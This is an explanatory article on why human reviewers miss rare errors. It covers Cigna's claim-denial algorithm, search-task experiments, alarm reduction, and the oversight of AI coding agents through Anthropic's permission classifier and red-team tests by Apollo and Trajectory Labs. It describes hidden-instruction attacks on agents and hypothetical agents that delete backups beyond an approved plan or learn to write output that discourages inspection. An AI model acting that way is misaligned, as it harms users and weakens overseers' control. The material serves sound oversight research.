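The patient in ProPublica's main example, a physician, received a bill for a $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal to pay, saying that no earlier record showed a deficiency. An independent reviewer later found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. In that reviewer's judgement, then, the second Cigna review was also wrong, even though it referred to the patient's records.

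Cigna would have heard about few such errors through appeals. It estimated in one document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed right and wrong ones equally often. Patients would appeal only ten of the 200 wrong denials, and the doctors might never hear of those. A reviewer who judged the algorithm by the appeals she saw would think it far more accurate than it was.

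Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. It declined to give further details.

Regulators and legislators then took an interest, and ProPublica reported that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had asked Cigna for documents. The committee's chair noted that people in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for treatment, and that about 80 per cent of the appealed refusals were overturned. The 80 per cent figure is not an error rate for PXDX, because it covers a different kind of decision and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

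Patients also sued Cigna in California, and in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) they accuse its doctors of using the algorithm to deny thousands of claims at once without meaningful medical review. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports Cigna's answer that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it. The judge ruled partly in Cigna's favour, but the case continued. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated 12 August removed one plaintiff and left two, who hope to represent a wider class of patients. Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that both sides were still completing their searches. They had also agreed to question Cigna's witnesses only once for this case and a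 similar one in Connecticut. The company and its former employees still disagree about what the doctors saw on their screens before they signed, and that testimony could settle the question.

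## Countermeasures that have been tested

Psychologists have tried for about twenty years to make people miss fewer rare threats, and most of their attempts have failed. The remedy with the best experimental support is planting threats so that people encounter them more often.

### Planted targets

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) describes seven experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. Wolfe's team had people search in pairs, forced them to answer more slowly, put several targets into one picture and tried other changes. By Peltier and Becker's account, people got better at finding rare targets only when they were given short periods of searching in which targets were common and they received feedback.

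*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants searched 1,000 X-ray pictures of luggage without feedback, and 2 per cent of the pictures contained a target. Ten times during the search, the experimenters inserted a burst of 40 pictures, half of them with a target, and told participants after each picture whether they were right. Participants then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the common ones. They also raised more false alarms, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had made them readier to report a target but no better at recognising one. The bursts added 400 pictures to every 1,000 real ones.

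Professionals gained more from bursts, which also raised sensitivity (d′) in later studies of newly trained airport officers and of cytologists, who examine cell samples for signs of cancer. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts improve sensitivity only in tasks where rarity has lowered it. They add that the effect fades within a few dozen pictures, so a screener would need bursts throughout the day.

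*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested planted targets scattered through the task. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. For half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, each containing a T and followed by three seconds of feedback. The other students got 50 extra displays in a single burst. Both methods raised the share of real targets that students found, by about the same amount.

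In the fourth experiment, 81 students looked for either a T or an O. They found 74.4 per cent of the real targets when extra ones were planted, compared with 68.7 per cent when none were. The gain was modest, since they still missed about four fifths as many real targets as they did without planting. False alarms stayed below 2 per cent. With planted targets, students took about 5 per cent longer to decide that a display was empty, and had to search 50 extra displays for every 150 real ones.

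Hits rose and false alarms did not, so the researchers infer that people became better at finding targets. But false alarms were so rare that they would hardly have increased even if people had just become more willing to report a target. Many vigilance experiments have the same problem.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In the second experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, students found more real targets of that kind but no more of the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that people looked first at letters that resembled the target they had met most often, and did not examine more letters in total, which may explain this result. A guard whose employer always tests her with a man climbing the fence may likewise get quicker at spotting climbers but no better at spotting a thief who walks through the gate in a borrowed uniform.

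Airports already use threat image projection software, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener at once when she has found it. Many countries require the software, mainly for training and monitoring. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard must take remedial training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted the software compared with those that had not. The authorities keep the performance data secret, so outsiders cannot check how large the gain is or which planted images produce it.

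The guard at the north fence hears about 100 false alarms and one true one in 10,000 hours. The owner would have to stage about 32 intrusions in that time, or one every 13 days, to make a quarter of her alarms true, the same share as the displays that had a target in the first probe experiment. He could probably do that, but nearly every person she found at the fence would then be a colleague, and she might go out to meet a burglar thinking he was another test.

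### A second reader

If two reviewers each miss 30 per cent of threats independently, both will miss only 9 per cent. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a fifth of the threats are nearly invisible and both reviewers miss all of them, while each independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, but both miss about 21 per cent. False alarms also rise if either reviewer can raise one. Two reviewers who each wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless items could flag up to 20 per cent between them.

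Reviews disagree even about what the 2007 luggage experiments found. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites them as evidence that double reading reduces the effect, whereas *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites them as evidence that it does not. Both could be partly right if pairs miss fewer targets than single readers but still do worse when targets become rare. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, cite a laboratory study in which pairs missed fewer cancers on mammograms than single readers did, and another study in which misses fell when each person looked for a different kind of target. Dividing the work this way might suit a team that reviews AI output for several kinds of error.

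Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader. They modelled one condition on breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each image and a third settles disagreements. In this condition, seven pairs of observers searched images, 4 per cent of which contained a target. In the other condition, only one observer searched each image, and the researchers filled the time saved with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target to 44 per cent. The observers knew about the planted targets and their purpose, as radiologists would have to.

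When the target was a letter, planted targets probably raised the hit rate, and there was weak evidence that they also raised d′. Chen and Howe then used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. The hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 per cent, and d′ did not improve. The researchers had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but instead advised against one.

Their result is less discouraging for places where false alarms do little harm. An airport might accept more bag searches to find more targets, whereas a screening service would have to recall many healthy women. The comparison is also limited because few people took part, most were students without medical training, and the two conditions used different rules for combining the reviewers' answers. The workload also differed. In the letter experiment, observers took 22.8 seconds to decide that a target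 was absent with planted targets, and 13.5 seconds with a second reader.

### Scoring a reviewer of AI output

Planted errors can also supply the number missing from most workplace records, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Suppose a company plants 50 known errors among the AI-written reports that an employee checks, and she catches 40. Her estimated catch rate, p̂, is 80 per cent. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval for the true rate, with n = 50 and z = 1.96:

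[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n) ≈ 0.67 to 0.89

The company cannot tell whether she misses one error in three or one in nine. If she catches 35 of the next 50, the fall from 80 to 70 per cent could easily be due to chance. To estimate her detection rate to within about five percentage points either side, the company would need to plant roughly 250 errors, or one every working day for a year.

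The company also needs to count the sound reports that she rejects, because an employee who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for differences between planted and real errors. Suppose the company plants only obvious errors, such as a total that does not add up. Of the AI system's own errors, 30 per cent are obvious and 70 per cent are subtle, such as a plausible sentence that misstates a contract. If the employee catches 80 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, her true catch rate is 38 per cent (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), but the test would put it at about 80 per cent. Planting more obvious errors would narrow the interval around that wrong figure.

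A planted error may also stand out because a person wrote it and an AI system wrote the text around it. The employee would then learn to spot the insertions, and her score would rise even though she caught no more real errors. Reusing mistakes that the system actually made, in their original wording, avoids this problem, but it leaves out any kind of mistake that nobody has discovered yet. Someone also has to remove the planted errors she misses before they reach a customer. Anthropic's study of permission prompts avoided this danger by changing the command that testers saw but not the one that ran.

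### Fewer alarms

Hospitals have reduced alarms by a larger proportion than any experiment has reduced missed detections. *Novel approach to cardiac alarm management on telemetry units* (Whalen et al., 2014) describes a Boston hospital ward where staff widened the heart-rate limits on the monitors and removed audible warnings that switched off without anyone responding. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent. The ward recorded no harm from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for patients in cardiac or respiratory arrest fell by half.

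*A Team-Based Approach to Reducing Cardiac Monitor Alarms* (Dandoy et al., 2014) reports that alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day in a children's bone marrow transplant unit. Staff set alarm limits to suit each child's age, reviewed the limits and changed the electrodes daily, and took children off monitors they no longer needed.

These were before-and-after comparisons, so other changes on the wards could have contributed, though hardly enough to explain such large drops in alarms. The evidence on harm is much weaker, because arrests are rare on a single ward and their number could halve by chance. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses responding more slowly under heavy alarm loads, so fewer alarms should help nurses respond faster to the rest, but a lower count alone does not show that they do.

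If the limit is wider, some real problems no longer set off the alarm. Delaying the alarm also has a drawback. In the Kenyan newborn unit, a 30-second delay would have prevented most alarms, but nurses would have heard every lasting alarm half a minute later. Changing electrodes and repairing sensors removes false alarms without hiding or delaying true ones. The warehouse owner should therefore cut down the bush before he makes the sensor less sensitive.

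### Motivation and reward

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports five experiments on whether people search better when they have more reason to care. In four of them, untrained volunteers looked for cancer in 500 mammograms, 20 of which showed cancer. Each condition had 20 volunteers.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some volunteers after each block that they were missing about 40 per cent of the cancers, and that most people missed 20 per cent. The figures were invented. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than those who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and d′ did not change reliably. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. In the second experiment, the researchers gave bad marks for both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both. False alarms rose again, and misses did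 not reliably fall.

The researchers also asked some people to sign a pledge to search as well as they could. Those who signed missed the T less often when searching for it among Ls, but signing made no difference when people searched mammograms, perhaps because volunteers already took looking for cancer seriously. In the last experiment, some people read a passage stressing that people die when cancers are missed, while others read neutral facts about screening. The first group missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms.

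This is the most attractive result of the five because a short passage costs almost nothing, but it comes from 40 people in one session. An employee who saw the same appeal every morning might soon stop reading it, as with any repeated warning. Invented bad marks would stop working even sooner, because staff would lose trust in their employer once they compared scores.

Financial rewards have produced mixed results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues ran four online experiments with 36 people each. Participants looked for three targets that appeared at different rates, and earned points towards a £25 lottery. When rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did. The researchers cite one earlier study in which higher rewards restored detection of rare targets, and two with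 contrary findings.

An employer can pay a bonus for catching a threat only if he knows the threat was real. At the warehouse, he would have to pay guards for catching planted intruders, because real ones come too rarely for a bonus to matter. He would also need to penalize false alarms in some way, or a guard could earn more by reporting everything.

### Breaks, rotation and selection

The oldest experiments on vigilance give some support for rest. Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching his clock with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline in detection. Rotation therefore suits a guard who watches one screen for hours. It should help less with habituation that builds over weeks, because people in Vance and colleagues' experiments recovered only part of their response overnight.

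*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites recent research suggesting that people who read mammograms for a living may not show the decline in vigilance that breaks are meant to prevent. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a related remedy in a randomised trial with about 1.2 million women in England. Two readers normally examine each batch of mammograms in the same order, so if they tire, they tire on the same women. For half the batches in the trial, one reader worked in the opposite order, and the two readers together found cancer at almost exactly the same rate as in the other batches. The readers were free to take breaks, so the result does not show that breaks are unnecessary. But it suggests that rearranging work to spread out tiredness may achieve little where tiredness causes few misses.

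Employers could also choose people who are good at finding rare targets. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search with rare targets and a set of short tests. Visual memory, sustained attention, control of attention, introversion and performance in a search with common targets together explained more than half of the variation in how well the students searched. Performance with common targets alone accounted for about 45 per cent (a correlation of 0.67), so an employer might learn much of what they need from a test with 54 displays. Peltier and Becker describe the work as largely exploratory. They tested the students only once, and a person who starts out well may still habituate over a year of uneventful shifts.

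### Asking reviewers of AI less often

Permission prompts appear often but few deserve a refusal, so designers of AI agents have tried to ask people fewer questions. An agent might ask only about consequential actions, such as deleting files or spending money. This should raise the share of prompts that deserve a refusal. The model of limited attention described earlier suggests that a reviewer could then catch more dangerous actions in total, provided that the agent still asks her about most of them.

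In the one direct test, Yan's participants did no better with fewer prompts. But the test was too short to infer much about a programmer who sees a hundred prompts a day.

Another option is to have users review a plan before the agent starts, instead of reviewing each step. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than prompts, which suggests that they read the plans, though nobody has reported planting a dangerous step in a plan to see whether users catch it. A plan also leaves out whatever the agent decides later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A reviewer could approve a sensible plan to tidy a database and never learn that the agent deleted the backups while carrying it out.

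### Automated screening as the default

Anthropic has gone furthest in replacing the prompt. On 14 August 2026, its classifier became the default check for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud platforms still had to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic said that most Claude apps would follow the next week on the same three plans, and that Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their default changed. The Enterprise switch had therefore apparently not yet happened.

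Under the new default, the classifier checks each action and lets safe ones go ahead without a prompt. If it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking for manual approval.

In Anthropic's study, a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, and many users had already written rules that let almost any command run without review. The classifier sets aside the broadest of those rules, so it now checks some commands that nobody was checking before.

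Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure measures the error rate in ordinary use.

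In a second outside test of the classifier, Trajectory Labs used hidden instructions to try to make an agent harm its user in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 per cent even with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards. This left the classifier almost nothing to improve, so the result is weaker evidence for it than it first appears.

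The classifier also makes mistakes, and the person who might have caught them no longer sees the command. By Anthropic's figures, the loss of human review matters little on average, because the testers stopped very few of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. It could matter a lot for a programmer who reads every command and knows that a harmless-looking folder holds the only copy of a client's data. She can switch back to manual approval, but many people keep the default setting.

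People's mistakes also vary more than a classifier's. If an attacker finds wording that gets past the classifier, it may work against every user at once. And a person who no longer sees individual commands may lose track of what the agent does. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does alone, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems, meaning those that serve real customers.

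The classifier also blocks some harmless commands. In March, Anthropic put the rate at about 0.4 per cent in real use, and it did not update that figure in its August announcement. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about a tenth of recent sessions included a block, but there is no count of how many were correct. Anthropic also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use the classifier complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway.

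The share of remaining prompts that are dangerous may matter as much as the number of prompts removed. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89 per cent of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's study, and 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. If it referred every block to the user, she would see about five prompts per 1,000 commands, and nearly one in five would be dangerous, so she would have far more reason to read each one. But if she still approved half of the dangerous ones, the arrangement would stop only about 45 per cent of dangerous commands, roughly half of what the classifier would stop alone. Anthropic has therefore designed the classifier never to approve a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these has to leave the automatic mode or run the command herself.

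### Proposals that still need trials

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities the job requires, and they list measures that developers and employers could take. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no trials of its own. The table lists their main proposals alongside the nearest evidence.

| Proposal | What it involves | Nearest trial |
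|---|---|---|
| Action gating | The agent stops for approval before a consequential step | Yan's shorter set of prompts, with no gain |
| Batch review | A person reviews a finished piece of work as one set of changes | No trial reported |
| Automated pre-checks | Software checks whatever needs no human judgement | Anthropic's classifier, tested by its maker |
| Planted errors | A missed error leads to a break, a rotation or retraining | Gains in visual search, but no controlled trial with AI output |
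| Recording a view first | The reviewer decides before she sees the agent's answer | Less reliance on wrong advice in one experiment |
| Breaks and rotation | Reviewers rest, change tasks or share long watches | Mackworth's clock, but no trial with AI reviewers |
| Separate roles | Nobody approves output that she benefits from | No trial reported |
| Tracking requests for evidence | Records show whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise | None, because the proposal is new |
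| Tracking the agent's style | Analysts check whether its output becomes easier to skim as she tires | None, because the proposal is new |

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment comparing several designs that made people think before they accepted an AI system's advice, including one that made them decide for themselves first. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing people an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its review software by popularity might reject the more effective option.

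The closest study of planted errors in AI output is by Dissanayake and colleagues. The programmers improved after feedback, but the study had no comparison group without feedback.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors, breaks and separate roles do not rely on reviewers noticing their own decline. Habituated and tired people may both misjudge their own alertness, which is a good reason to try these measures first.

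Some other proposals involve monitoring the reviewer, such as recording whether she spends less time on each item while approving just as many. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that people may adapt to whatever an employer measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company times her can leave each item open for a minute while she reads something else.

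Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage closer inspection. This feedback loop is a prediction, but it gives developers a reason to check approvals against planted errors before training on them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit. A coding agent in ordinary use would usually fall outside this requirement.

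Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers can remain aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. As with double reading, the second person adds little if both make the same mistakes.

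These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how well overseers perform. It sets no minimum catch rate and does not mention planted errors or counts of misses. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard if, as Vance and colleagues argue, people habituate without being aware of it. Anthropic's testers stopped one dangerous action in seven, and a regulator could reasonably doubt that a reviewer with that catch rate provides effective oversight. But neither the regulator nor the employer would know the reviewer's rate without a similar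 test.
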